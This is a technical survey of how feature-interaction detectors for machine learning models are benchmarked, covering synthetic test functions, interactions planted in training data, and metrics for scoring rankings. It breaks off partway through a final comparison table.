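A plain product such as x₁x₂ is the easiest interaction to detect, because its mixed derivative is the same everywhere and it hardly matters which inputs a detector uses. Terms with a kink, such as |x₁ + x₂|, are harder for methods that differentiate at a single input. A logical rule that outputs one value when several conditions hold and another otherwise is harder still. The rule is flat almost everywhere, so a detector misses the interaction unless one of its contexts meets the conditions.

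Terms with more features produce more true pairs, but the interaction in each pair is weaker. For example, in a product of five features that are uniform between 0 and 1, averaging over three of them leaves the product of the other two with an eighth of the coefficient it would have as a separate term.

A test formula also needs main effects to expose two problems seen in the comparison of scores in different units. Large main effects of the interacting features lower their H-squared, and large main effects of other features cause group ablation to report false pairs.

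The range of the inputs can matter more than the formula. The table shows how much of a term's variance comes from pairwise interactions when the features are independent and uniform:

| Term | Inputs from −1 to 1 | Inputs from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 100% | 14% |
| \|x₁ + x₂\| | 80% | 0% |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 0% | 24% |

When inputs range from 0 to 1, a larger x₂ makes the product x₁x₂ larger on average, so most of the product's variance counts as main effects. The absolute value leaves positive inputs unchanged. When inputs are centred on zero, all the variance of the triple product comes from the three-way interaction, because each pair's effect averages to zero over the third feature.

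Irrelevant features, which the formula doesn't contain, make the search harder. Eight true pairs are 18% of the 45 pairs among 10 features, but only 2% of the 435 pairs among 30. Irrelevant features are also the easiest to reject, at least for a detector that measures absolute strength. A detector is more likely to wrongly flag a feature that has a strong main effect but no interaction.

Noise matters only if the detector works on a trained model, which can learn false interactions from it.

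### The ten functions F1 to F10

A widely used test set comes from the paper that introduced NID. Tsang, Cheng and Liu wrote ten functions of ten features, with products, exponentials, logarithms, absolute values and trigonometric terms that join between two and five features. F1 is the function by Hooker that Sorokina and colleagues also used. F5 is one of the shorter ones:

F5(x) = 1/(1 + x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + √(exp(x₄ + x₅)) + |x₆ + x₇| + x₈x₉x₁₀

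Its answer key has eight pairs:

- (x₁, x₂), (x₁, x₃) and (x₂, x₃) from the fraction
- (x₄, x₅) from the square root
- (x₆, x₇) from the absolute value
- (x₈, x₉), (x₈, x₁₀) and (x₉, x₁₀) from the product

√(exp(x₄ + x₅)) equals exp(x₄/2) × exp(x₅/2), which is a product, although the sum in the exponent makes it look additive.

Two of the ten functions are variants of others in the suite. F2 is F1 with absolute values and added constants, and F4 is F3 plus the term (x₁x₄)². An average over the suite therefore counts two structures twice.

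Tsang, Cheng and Liu generated 30,000 points per function and drew all features uniformly between −1 and 1, except in F1, where they kept the ranges from earlier papers. In *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reused the formulas to test DIAMOND, a method that decides which pairs to report. They added 20 irrelevant features and drew all features between 0 and 1. They also split higher-order terms into pairs for the answer key, as Tsang, Cheng and Liu had done in their pairwise tests.

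The new range changes which labels are correct. When the inputs lie between 0 and 1, |x₆ + x₇| equals x₆ + x₇, so one of the eight pairs of F5 no longer interacts. When they lie between −1 and 1, that pair interacts, but the three pairs from x₈x₉x₁₀ have no interaction on average. A detector that averages before squaring would give those three pairs a score of zero, although they interact under Friedman and Popescu's condition, and the test would count that as an error.

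### What the labels are worth

Gao and Sun audited this answer key with inputs between 0 and 1. They measured a pair's strength as the square root of its interaction energy, divided by the function's standard deviation. Of the 104 true pairs, 40 fall below 2%. Splitting higher-order terms produced 38 of these, and the other two don't interact at all. The formulas show that those two are (x₆, x₇) in F5 and (x₃, x₆) in F7. F7 contains max(x₃x₄ + x₆, 0), which is just x₃x₄ + x₆ when inputs are never negative.

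The weak pairs are concentrated in a few functions. Gao and Sun's own method, applied to a neural network, returned exactly the 64 pairs above the 2% line, so the lengths of its lists show the distribution:

| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 | F7 | F8 | F9 | F10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a "true" label | 11 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 104 |
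| Strength above 2% | 7 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 64 |

In F7, ten of the 14 true pairs come from −1/(1 + (x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈)²). The squared product of five numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/243, so this term stays close to −1 and its ten pairs barely affect the output.

F6 has a different problem, a large standard deviation caused by its term exp(|x₃ + x₄| + 1), which runs from about 2.7 to 20. Another term, cos(x₅ + x₆ − x₈), stays between −0.42 and 1, and all three pairs in the cosine fall below the line. The same cosine could pass in a function with a smaller standard deviation. Tsang, Cheng and Liu noticed that a third term, √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), is close to a sum of three parabolas, and that one of their networks learned it as main effects.

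Such labels distort recall, the share of true pairs that a detector finds. A detector that returned all 64 stronger pairs and nothing else would have a recall of only 62% over the suite and 21% on F7. One that returned 44 of the stronger pairs and 30 of the weak ones would miss 20 interactions that matter, yet its recall would be 71%. A detector can reach perfect recall only by reporting two interactions that don't exist.

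The 2% threshold is also a choice, and it matches the one built into Gao and Sun's method. Their method's recall on interactions above it will therefore look good, so a fair comparison should use several thresholds. The audit holds only for inputs between 0 and 1.

One remedy is to count weak pairs as neither right nor wrong. Tsang, Cheng and Liu did something similar when they chose the formula for NID. They counted the correct groups ranked ahead of the first false one, and ignored any group that was only part of a larger true interaction.

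### Functions with a truth at one input

F1 to F10 suit global detectors. To test ArchDetect, a local detector, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu wrote four functions of 40 features. Every feature is 1 in the input to explain and −1 in the baseline. Three of the functions use an AND rule, which outputs 1 if every listed feature has its required value and −1 otherwise. Each function also includes the sum of all 40 features as main effects.

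| Interaction terms | True pairs, out of 780 |
|---|---|
| Products within x₁–x₁₀, and of each of x₁₁–x₂₀ with each of x₂₁–x₃₀ | 145 |
| AND(x₁–x₂₀ all 1) + AND(x₁₁–x₃₀ all 1) | 335 |
| AND(x₁–x₂₀ all −1) + AND(x₁₁–x₃₀ all 1) | 335 |
| AND(x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = −1) + AND(x₁₁–x₃₀ all 1) | 193 |

To see why the AND rules are difficult, take x₁ and x₂ in the rule that requires x₁ through x₂₀ to all be 1. If the other 18 features are all 1, the rule outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and −1 in the other three cases. The finite difference is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. If any of the 18 is −1, all four outputs are −1 and the difference is 0. The pair therefore interacts in only one of the 262,144 possible settings of those 18 features, and a detector that samples contexts at random will almost never draw that one.

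ArchDetect always tests that context, and its second context reveals a rule requiring −1. ArchDetect can also detect the rule that mixes 1, 1 and −1, since each of the rule's three pairs interacts in one of the two contexts. A rule requiring x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = x₄ = −1 would break ArchDetect's assumption about mixed contexts, but the test contains no such rule. ArchDetect scores perfectly on these functions, while the other detectors do little better than chance on the AND rules. Its perfect scores therefore confirm that it works when its assumption holds, but they are little evidence of how it performs on inputs for which the assumption fails.

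The answer key also applies only to this input and this baseline. With a baseline of all zeros, no feature could be −1, so the rule requiring x₁ to x₂₀ to be −1 would be constant. Then 145 of that function's 335 true pairs would stop interacting, even though the formula is the same.

### Null, sparse and correlated designs

Neither suite contains a function without interactions, and both use independent features. Gao and Sun fill these gaps with four designs. Each has 20,000 rows, standard normal features, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. They run every design with 10, 30 and 50 features (45, 435 and 1,225 pairs) and repeat each run with 20 random seeds.

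The sparse design has three interactions, however many features there are:

1.5x₀x₁ + x₂x₃ + 0.75x₄x₅ + sin(x₆) + 0.5x₇² + 0.5x₈

Every true pair in this design enters the formula as a product of its two features, with a known strength, and no pair is negligible, so it is clear which pairs a detector should find. But the design is an easy test, because the interactions account for 76% of the formula's variance and the noise adds only about 1%. It also has no feature with both a main effect and an interaction, so it can't show whether a detector separates the two on the same feature.

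Deleting the three products gives a null design, in which every reported pair is an error. The curved main effects, sin(x₆) and 0.5x₇², matter here because a flexible model can fit part of a curve through a pair of features. If all main effects were straight lines, a linear model would fit the data exactly, and few models would need to use features jointly.

A model can learn false interactions in a null design even when the formula has no curves. Gao and Sun give the example of two features that are each −1 or 1, with ax₁ + bx₂ as the truth. A small decision tree might split on x₁, and then on x₂ only where x₁ is 1. Because x₂ has no effect where x₁ is −1, the tree contains an interaction of (b/2)x₁x₂. The same learning algorithm may well build the same tree from fresh data. A detector that reports the pair describes the tree correctly even though the data contain no interaction, so a null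 design needs one run on the formula and another on the fitted model.

The two remaining designs add correlated copies of features. One is a second null design with main effects in x₀, x₁ and x₄. In it, x₂ is a noisy copy of x₀ and x₃ is a noisy copy of x₁, each with a correlation of 0.9 to its original. A tester can make such a copy by adding 0.9 times the original to 0.44 times fresh noise.

The other design keeps the copies and adds the interaction x₀x₁, which creates three proxy pairs. The products x₂x₁ and x₀x₃ each have a correlation of 0.9 with the true product x₀x₁, so either alone would explain 81% of its variance. The product of the two copies, x₂x₃, would still explain 66%. A model can therefore spread the true interaction over several pairs with little loss of accuracy. Gao and Sun score against the generating function, so they count all three proxies as false. A tester who wants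 to describe the fitted model should list the proxies separately.

### Separate controls for strength and correlation

The four designs fix the strength of the interactions and the correlation between features. Two test families from 2026 let testers vary such properties one at a time.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, built theirs to judge explanations such as partial dependence curves, but it works for detectors too. It has eight normally distributed features and the same correlation ρ between every two of them. The function combines an additive part A, made of linear and curved main effects, with an interaction part H:

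H(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 0.8x₅x₆

f(x) = κ(√(1 − τ) · A(x) + √τ · H(x))

Selbæk and Hammer scale A and H to a variance of 1, then use κ to set the standard deviation of f to 2.5. The control τ is the share of the variance that comes from interactions. This works because H has no main effects. When x₁ and x₂ are independent and average zero, their product averages x₁ × 0 = 0 at any fixed x₁.

They vary τ from 0 to 0.75 with independent features, then fix τ at 0.2 and use feature correlations of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.85. Each dataset has 2,000 rows. In the regression version, the noise's standard deviation is 30% of the function's. Unlike in Gao and Sun's sparse design, several features have both a main effect and an interaction, so raising τ tests whether a detector responds to the interaction alone.

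The two controls stop being independent once ρ is above zero. A little algebra shows why:

x₁x₂ = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 − (x₁ − x₂)²/2

The first part is additive, and the second shrinks as the two features become more alike. Separate curves in x₁ and x₂ can reproduce 30% of the product's variance at a correlation of 0.3, 78% at 0.6 and 97% at 0.85. At 0.85, the formula still has its three interactions, but the data show little evidence of them. Missing them there is hardly a mistake unless the detector works directly on the formula.

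Gao and Sun's copies pose a different problem because the interacting features x₀ and x₁ remain independent of each other. Main effects therefore can't replace their product, but interactions between other pairs can. A test of correlated features should include both kinds of correlation, because a detector may handle only one of them well.

Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, vary correlation and the order of the interactions. Their functions have nine features between −1 and 1, the last three of them irrelevant, and the basic version is:

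f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ + … + x₆ + x₁x₂ + x₁exp(x₃) + x₁² x₄ + x₁² log(|x₅| + 1) + sin(πx₁x₆)

All five interactions involve x₁, because SAILS analyses one chosen feature at a time, but they deliberately take different forms. The terms x₁x₂ and x₁exp(x₃) are linear in x₁ for any fixed value of the other feature. The next two terms each multiply a function of x₁ by a function of the other feature, and the sine term can't be factored this way.

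A second setting keeps the formula but correlates x₁ with other features, including the irrelevant x₇ (at about 0.85). This exposes detectors that report correlation as interaction. The last two settings return to independent features. One adds x₁x₂x₃ to the formula, and the other adds that term plus cos(πx₁x₂x₄) and x₁² x₅x₆². The number of interacting pairs grows from five to six and then to eight, so a tester who scores all pairs, not only those with x₁, has to update the answer key.

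Heiß and colleagues draw 1,000 rows, add noise with a fifth of the function's variance, and repeat each setting 30 times. They apply SAILS to the true function and to four kinds of trained model. The family has no way to control interaction strength, so it complements Selbæk and Hammer's rather than replacing it.

### A specification for a sound test set

- Include products, terms with a kink and logical rules. Put higher-order terms in functions of their own, with an answer key that lists whole groups as well as pairs.
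- Give some interacting features main effects, and vary the ratio between the two until the main effects dominate.
- Choose the input distribution before writing the answer key. Calculate every pair's strength on that distribution, publish the numbers, and report recall at several thresholds.
- For local detectors, publish the input and the baseline with the formula. Include at least one rule that requires two features at their input values and two at the baseline.
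- Include a null design with curved main effects, once with independent features and once with correlated ones.
- Correlate interacting features with each other in one design and with outside copies in another, and list the proxy pairs separately.
- Run each design with 10, 30 and 50 features, at more than one noise level and with at least 20 random seeds.
- Keep any function that helped to tune a detector out of the comparison.

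## Planting interactions in training data and checking that the model learned them

Analysts use detectors on trained models, so a realistic test involves planting an interaction in a dataset, training a model on that data, and giving the detector only the model. If the detector misses the planted interaction, the detector may be at fault, or the model may never have learned the interaction. If the detector reports an interaction that nobody planted, the model may still have learned it.

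Some testers avoid having to check what a network learned by setting its weights by hand. Others train on a task that they believe no model can solve without the planted interaction, and keep only models that make no errors. Jumelet and Zuidema call the hand-built networks "glass boxes" and the trained ones "grey boxes".

### Networks built by hand

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built four small LSTM networks. Two of them perform the same task, deciding whether a string of the letters a, b, c and d contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", possibly with other letters in between. One network keeps seven running counts, including how many b's have an a somewhere before them. The other simulates an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads, and checks whether it ends in an accepting state. Both networks classify every string correctly.

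The networks still contain different interactions. The table shows each network's score for "yes" as letters in the string "abb" are replaced with d, which completes no listed sequence here. The automaton's two possible outputs are written as 1 and 0. The counting network's scores follow from the weights that Hao published.

| String | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| abb | 0.84 | 1 |
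| adb (first b removed) | 0.54 | 1 |
| dbb (a removed) | 0 | 0 |
| ddb (both removed) | 0 | 0 |
| Finite difference for a and the first b | 0.30 | 0 |

In the counting network, a second b raises the score, so the a and the first b interact. In the automaton network, the last b is enough for the full score, and the finite difference is zero. An answer key based on the task alone would be wrong for at least one of these networks, even though both have perfect accuracy.

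Hao tested five methods that score single features rather than interactions, and all five gave wrong results on these networks with hand-set weights. In a similar test of interaction detectors, the tester would know the correct answers exactly, because they could calculate every output from the network's design. But hand-set weights may be unlike trained ones. Hao's networks use constants of 50 to hold their internal gates fully open or shut, which leaves almost no gradient there. A gradient method might therefore fail on such a network but work on a trained one.

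### Small networks trained on formal languages

Jumelet and Zuidema trained their models instead. They generated strings from a formal grammar, corrupted a copy of each with a minimal change, and trained networks to tell the originals from the corrupted copies. The networks were LSTMs with one layer and 20 hidden units, and all reached 100% accuracy on both the training strings and the held-out fifth. Transformers gave similar results.

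They scored the detectors by average relative rank. For each symbol in a true pair, this metric ranks the symbol's interactions from weakest to strongest, starting at 0, and divides the true partner's rank by the highest possible rank. In a string of five symbols, the ranks run from 0 to 4, so a partner with rank 2 gets 2/4 = 0.5. The metric then averages over all true pairs and strings. Random scores give about 0.5, and 1 means that the true partner always had the strongest interaction. The metric compares a pair only with pairs that share one of its symbols, so a detector can get a perfect result even if it gives its highest score to two irrelevant symbols elsewhere in the string.

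The simplest language is the identity rule. A string is well-formed if its first two symbols are the same, and everything after them is random. With three possible symbols, "aabcb" is well-formed and "cabcb" is corrupted. The only true pair consists of the first two symbols. Jumelet and Zuidema tried a baseline of zeros and two baselines that average over strings drawn from the data:

| Detector | Zeros | Well-formed strings | Corrupted strings |
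|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The squared mixed derivative, which needs no baseline, scored 0.93, and the version multiplied by the input scored 0.66. Changing the baseline from well-formed to corrupted strings raised Archipelago from worse than chance to perfect and lowered Integrated Hessians from perfect to worse than chance. All the scores came from the same network, so the differences come from the detector and its baseline, which determines what strings the detector compares.

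Archipelago, the full method by Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, uses ArchDetect to group features, then gives each group a score that includes main effects. A low rank could therefore come from the grouping or the formula for scoring groups, and ArchDetect's own pair scores might have done better.

Group ablation's perfect score is also surprising because the method doesn't subtract main effects. With a well-formed baseline, replacing both of the first two symbols gives another well-formed string, while replacing only one usually breaks the rule. The true pair therefore stands out because replacing it changes the output so little. The published formula should rank that pair last, so the perfect score presumably depends on the sign the experiment used for ranking.

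The second language, Dyck-2, consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, such as "([])[]". The true pairs are the brackets that open and close each other. Jumelet and Zuidema used 15,000 strings of up to 20 brackets, and corrupted a string by changing one bracket into any other. They tried more baselines here, including one that swaps each bracket for the same bracket of the other type, and one that draws replacements to fit the brackets that remain:

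| Detector | Zeros | Other bracket type | Well-formed strings | Corrupted strings | Fitted to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.884 | 0.956 |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.250 | 0.554 | – |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.895 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.820 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | 0.665 | – |

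The squared mixed derivative fell to 0.413, below chance. Swapping the bracket type worked best as a baseline, but Jumelet and Zuidema point out that this baseline depends on the bracket task and has no obvious equivalent in natural language, which they examined in a separate case study.

A third language contained palindromes, with different symbols for the two halves, as in "abBA". The two Shapley indices and group ablation were perfect or nearly perfect with a baseline of well-formed strings, while Integrated Hessians reached at most 0.693. With a baseline of zeros, the three successful methods scored slightly below chance. So no single baseline was best for all three of these small artificial languages.

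### What perfect accuracy proves

Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a model can reach perfect accuracy on these tasks only by relying on the rules of the grammar. Jumelet (2024) makes the same argument in *Finding Structure in Language Models*. The argument holds for the identity rule but not for Dyck-2.

Any network that solves the identity task must contain the planted interaction between the first two symbols. Without it, the network's score would be g(first symbol) + h(second symbol) when the rest of the string is fixed. The scores of "aa" and "bb" would then have the same total as those of "ab" and "ba", because both totals equal g(a) + g(b) + h(a) + h(b). But a network that classifies all four correctly must score "aa" and "bb" above its threshold and "ab" and "ba" below it, so the totals can't be equal. The network may also contain other interactions, as long as they are too weak to change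 a classification.

A network could reach 100% accuracy on the Dyck-2 training and test strings by comparing bracket counts, without learning which bracket closes which. Every well-formed string has as many opening as closing brackets of each type, round and square, and changing a single bracket always makes at least one of these pairs of counts unequal. Such a network would also accept "([)]" and "][", but the data contain no corrupted strings with balanced counts. Counting would also work for the palindromes if each corruption changed a single symbol.

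The results on Dyck-2 suggest that the trained LSTM was doing more than counting. With the right baseline, group ablation and the Shapley interaction index ranked the true partner first in every string. A detector applied to a pure counter could hardly do that, because a counter ignores order and the detector would find ties. In the string "()()", for example, a counter would treat the first and last brackets exactly like the first and second.

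A success can therefore be more informative than a failure. When a detector recovers a planted structure this precisely, the model has almost certainly learned it, because such a match is very unlikely to occur by chance. Other detectors' failures on the same model are then evidence against those detectors. If every detector had failed, the experiment could not have shown whether the model hadn't learned the structure or the detectors had missed it.

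### Motifs planted in DNA

Greenside and colleagues planted interactions between motifs, short patterns of DNA letters that particular proteins bind to. They generated 60,000 random sequences of 200 letters. A third of them received one or two copies of the motif for the protein ELF1, a third received the motif for SIX5, and a third received both. Only sequences with both motifs counted as positive. They also added the motifs for AP1 and TAL1 to randomly chosen sequences in all three groups as decoys.

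A convolutional network trained on these sequences reached 100% accuracy on held-out ones. Greenside and colleagues then ran Deep Feature Interaction Maps on the positive sequences, replacing whole motifs instead of single letters. Only pairs of ELF1 and SIX5 scored high. Most of these pairs remained significant when compared with shuffled sequences, and no pair that included a decoy was significant. DeepLIFT and gradients gave the same result.

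Greenside and colleagues took the perfect accuracy as a sign that the network had learned the interaction. But no training sequence lacked both motifs, and this leaves room for an additive solution. Here are two hypothetical networks, with their outputs on the logit scale:

| Motifs in the sequence | In the training data | Additive network | Interacting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes, positive | 2 | 2 |
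| ELF1 only | Yes, negative | −2 | −2 |
| SIX5 only | Yes, negative | −2 | −2 |
| Neither | No | −6 | −2 |
| Finite difference | | 0 | 4 |

The two networks give identical outputs on every kind of sequence in the data. Their outputs differ only on sequences without either motif, which both sensibly classify as negative, so adding such sequences to the data would not have forced the network to learn an interaction either. The high scores for ELF1 and SIX5 are better evidence of an interaction than the accuracy is.

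The decoys, AP1 and TAL1, were also easy to reject because they had no effect on the label, so the network did not need them to predict it. A motif with a strong effect of its own but no interaction would have been a harder test.

### Motifs planted in immune receptors

In *Detecting statistical interactions in immune receptor data* (2025), Minotto, Hobæk Haff and colleagues varied the strength and frequency of the planted interaction. They simulated part of an antibody as a chain of 15 amino acids and represented it with about 215 yes-or-no features of the form "amino acid G is at position 8". A logistic formula determined whether the antibody bound to its target. In the main version, five of the features had main effects of +1 or −1, and two of those five also interacted, with a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8. Because of label noise, even a perfect model would get about 2.5% of the labels wrong.

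A given pair of amino acids occurs naturally in only about 2% of the chains, so Minotto and colleagues wrote the pair into a chosen share of them. They made 100 datasets for each setting and counted how often a method ranked the true pair first. These are the counts for glinternet, a logistic regression with pair terms and a penalty that removes weak terms, on datasets of 1,000 chains:

| Share of chains with the planted pair | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
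|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 30 | 77 | 78 |
| 20% | 12 | 32 | 78 | 91 |
| 10% | 8 | 29 | 80 | 97 |
| 5% | 6 | 16 | 73 | 93 |

Whether an interaction is detected depends most on its strength. The detector usually missed an interaction as large as a single main effect, but in most datasets it ranked first an interaction larger than all five main effects combined. The other methods showed a similar pattern.

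More surprisingly, when the interaction was strong, planting the pair in half of the chains gave worse results than planting it in a tenth. Minotto and colleagues suggest that the model can use main effects in place of the interaction. This is likely because they wrote both amino acids into a chain together, so few chains contain just one of them, and the model needs those chains to distinguish an interaction from two main effects.

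They checked this with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random binder above a random non-binder. They fitted a logistic regression on the true main effects, then added the true interaction. With 5,000 chains, the AUC rose by less than 0.001 when half of them contained the planted pair and by 0.012 when 5% did. A model could therefore miss the strongest planted interaction and lose almost no accuracy. In another version, the interacting amino acids had negligible effects of their own, and the AUC rose by 0.43. But the first regression in that version didn't include those two amino acids, so the larger gain doesn't measure the interaction alone.

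The number of chains made little difference to how well the methods detected pairs. When the pair was planted in 20% of the chains at strength 8, most methods ranked it first in more than 80 of the 100 datasets with 1,000 chains, and did slightly better with 10,000.

Three-way interactions were much harder to find. Glinternet and a related method, hierNet, can't represent them. Of the methods that ran on all 100 datasets, four can:

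- Monte Carlo logic regression and logicFS search for rules built from AND, OR and NOT.
- Iterative random forests look for features that repeatedly occur together in decision trees.
- NID reads the weights of a trained neural network.

With 1,000 chains, only Monte Carlo logic regression reliably ranked the three-way interaction first. All four methods improved with 10,000 chains, and those based on rules and trees did better than NID. When a method didn't rank the three-way interaction first, it usually ranked one of its pairs of features first. A fifth method, Bayesian logic regression, was so slow that Minotto and colleagues ran it on only ten datasets per setting. It found the three-way interaction in one of the ten datasets with 1,000 chains and in five of the ten with 10,000.

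These counts measure each method's whole procedure, including the model it fits. Minotto and colleagues did not separately check whether NID's networks had learned the three-way interaction, so NID's lower score may be due to the networks, the formula applied to their weights, or both.

### Separating the model's errors from the detector's

In *Enhancing Clinical Data Analysis by Explaining Interaction Effects between Covariates*, Shao, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) planted 20 products among 100 features, with coefficients between −10 and 10. They trained a network with ten hidden layers on 60% of their 50,000 rows, and it reached a test AUC of 0.950. Their detector divides the finite difference by the distances between the features' values and their baselines, then averages over the data. It gave clear scores to the ten strongest products, but its scores for the other ten were close to zero,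 much like those of pairs with no interaction.

Applied to the formula itself, this detector would return each product's exact coefficient, because every finite difference of θx₁x₂ is θ times the product of the two distances. The near-zero scores must therefore come from the network, as Shao and colleagues also concluded. The network had largely failed to learn half of the planted interactions, but a reader could not have detected this from the AUC of 0.950 or from the nearly perfect rank correlation between the scores and the true coefficients.

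Whether a model learns an interaction also depends on the interaction's form. In *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning*, Cui, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2022) planted six interactions between genes in real genetic data from the UK Biobank, a large health study. Two were products, two maxima and two squared differences. A neural network found them more accurately than regression and boosted trees, and it improved as the data grew from 40,000 to 120,000 people. The older approaches benefited less from the extra data because they made stronger assumptions about how genes act and interact. When Cui and colleagues planted only products of single genetic variants, the older approaches that represent each gene by one variant did as well as the network or better.

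Oh ran detection on both the true functions and fitted models, which offers a more general way to separate the two kinds of error. The tests used eight functions of eight features, such as x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄. For each, Oh trained a random forest, boosted trees (XGBoost) and a neural network on 3,000 rows with a little noise.

The table shows precision among the top k pairs, where k is the number of true pairs, averaged over the seven functions that have interactions. The first three rows average results from separate rankings for individual inputs, while H-squared ranks the pairs once for the whole model. The k-SII index is a variant of the Shapley interaction index, and TreeSHAP-IQ calculates Shapley interactions exactly for tree models. Oh's detector averages finite differences over random baselines while keeping the other features at their input values.

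| Detector | True function | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | – | 0.91 | 0.91 | – |
| Oh's detector | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| H-squared | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.15 |

k-SII makes almost no errors on the true functions, so its worse results on the fitted models originate in the models, which contain small interactions that the functions lack. Even when the models were fitted to the purely additive function, k-SII gave some pairs scores of up to 0.042 standard deviations of the output in the random forest and 0.012 in the neural network.

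Such small scores can change the ranking because a true interaction is also weak at some inputs. For a product term cxᵢxⱼ, the expected interaction at one input is c(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ)(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ), which is close to zero if either feature is near its mean. This small score still ranks above the other pairs on the true function, where they score exactly zero, but on a fitted model a small accidental interaction can score higher.

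The drop for H-squared has a different cause. When Oh averaged the local scores over inputs, the other detectors ranked the true pairs first for every function and every model, so the neural networks had learned the planted interactions and H-squared failed to find them. Its score of 0.15 is not far above the 0.06 or so that random rankings would give. H-squared probably fails because it divides the size of a pair's interaction by the size of the pair's joint effect. Two irrelevant features have almost no joint effect in a fitted model, so a tiny accidental interaction can make up most of it and give the pair a high score. This problem doesn't arise on the true function, where those features have no effect at all.

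Comparing detectors on the same model also helps separate the detector's errors from the model's. On the neural networks, Oh's detector scored 9 points below k-SII. Oh attributes the detector's lower precision on fitted models mainly to sampling noise in functions with several interactions.

When features are correlated, a model can learn a planted interaction through the wrong pair, with a correlated feature standing in for one of the planted ones. When one feature was nearly a copy of another, Oh's models relied mainly on one of the two, and XGBoost effectively did not use the copy at 72% of the inputs.

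### Checking that the model learned the interaction

The most direct check is to vary both planted features on held-out inputs, using all four combinations of two values each, and compare the model's finite difference with the formula's. Suppose the formula contains 5x₃x₄, and a tester sets each feature to 0.2 and 0.8 in every held-out row. The formula's finite difference is 5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.8. If the model's finite difference averages 1.7 and varies little between rows, the model has learned the interaction. If it averages 0.3, the model mostly hasn't. This calculation is itself a simple detector, but it is easy to trust because the tester knows which pair to examine, which values to use and what number to expect.

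For planted motifs, the tester can make four versions of the same background sequence: one with both motifs, one with each motif alone, and one with neither. The training data should also contain all four combinations. Otherwise the finite difference depends on how the model extrapolates, as in the DNA example.

In a classification task, the labels should also contain some noise. Without it, a model can keep lowering its training loss by making its logits larger, so the finite difference has no correct size. If 2.5% of the labels are wrong at random, the best logit is 3.66 for a sequence with both motifs and −3.66 for the other three kinds, and the finite difference should be about 7.3. An additive model can't produce these four values, so it can no longer match the data.

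Accuracy can show that a model learned the interaction only if the interaction affects accuracy. Before training a model, the tester should find out how far the best additive model falls short of the highest achievable accuracy on the same data. If the gap is as small as in the immune receptor data, high accuracy is not evidence that a model learned the interaction. If the gap is large, a model that closes it must have learned some interaction, though possibly between other features.

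The tester should also look for shortcuts the network could be using and build inputs on which they fail. For Dyck-2, a network that rejects strings with balanced counts but wrong nesting, such as "([)]", is doing more than counting brackets.

Finally, it helps to train the same kind of model on data without the planted interaction. Its finite differences for the same two features show how large an interaction can arise by accident, and the planted interaction should be clearly larger. Both models need training with several random seeds, since one network may learn an interaction that another misses.

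With these checks, a tester can usually tell where an error came from:

| Detector finds the pair in the formula | Model passes the four-combination check | Detector finds the pair in the model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Both work in this case |
| Yes | Yes | No | The detector fails on trained models, like H-squared in Oh's test |
| Yes | No | No | The model didn't learn the interaction, and the detector is right about the model |
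| Yes | No | Yes | The detector reports a false pair, or the check used the wrong values |
| No | Yes | No | The detector can't find this kind of interaction |

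## Scoring the detectors, and what comparisons have found

A detector scores every pair of features, and the answer key lists the pairs that actually interact. To compare detectors, a tester reduces each detector's ranking of the pairs to a single number, and the choice of metric can change which detector comes first.

### Four ways to score a ranking

Five features form ten pairs. Suppose that three of the ten interact, and that two invented detectors rank them like this:

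| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | true | false | true | false | false | true | false |
| Detector B | false | true | true | true | false | false | false |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random true pair ranks above a random false one, with ties counting as half. It is the same measure as the AUC in the immune receptor test, applied to pairs. With three true and seven false pairs, there are 21 comparisons. A's true pairs rank above 7, 6 and 4 false pairs, so its AUROC is 17/21 = 0.81.

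R-precision is the share of true pairs among the top R pairs, where R is the number of true pairs. A has two true pairs in its top three, so its R-precision is 2/3 = 0.67. Oh used the same metric on fitted models.

Recall among the top k is the share of all true pairs that appear in the first k places. With k = 5, A finds two of the three true pairs.

For each true pair, the share of true pairs is calculated from the top of the ranking down to and including that pair. Average precision is the mean of these shares. For A, the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average 0.72.

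| Metric | Detector A | Detector B | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| R-precision | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Recall among the top 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
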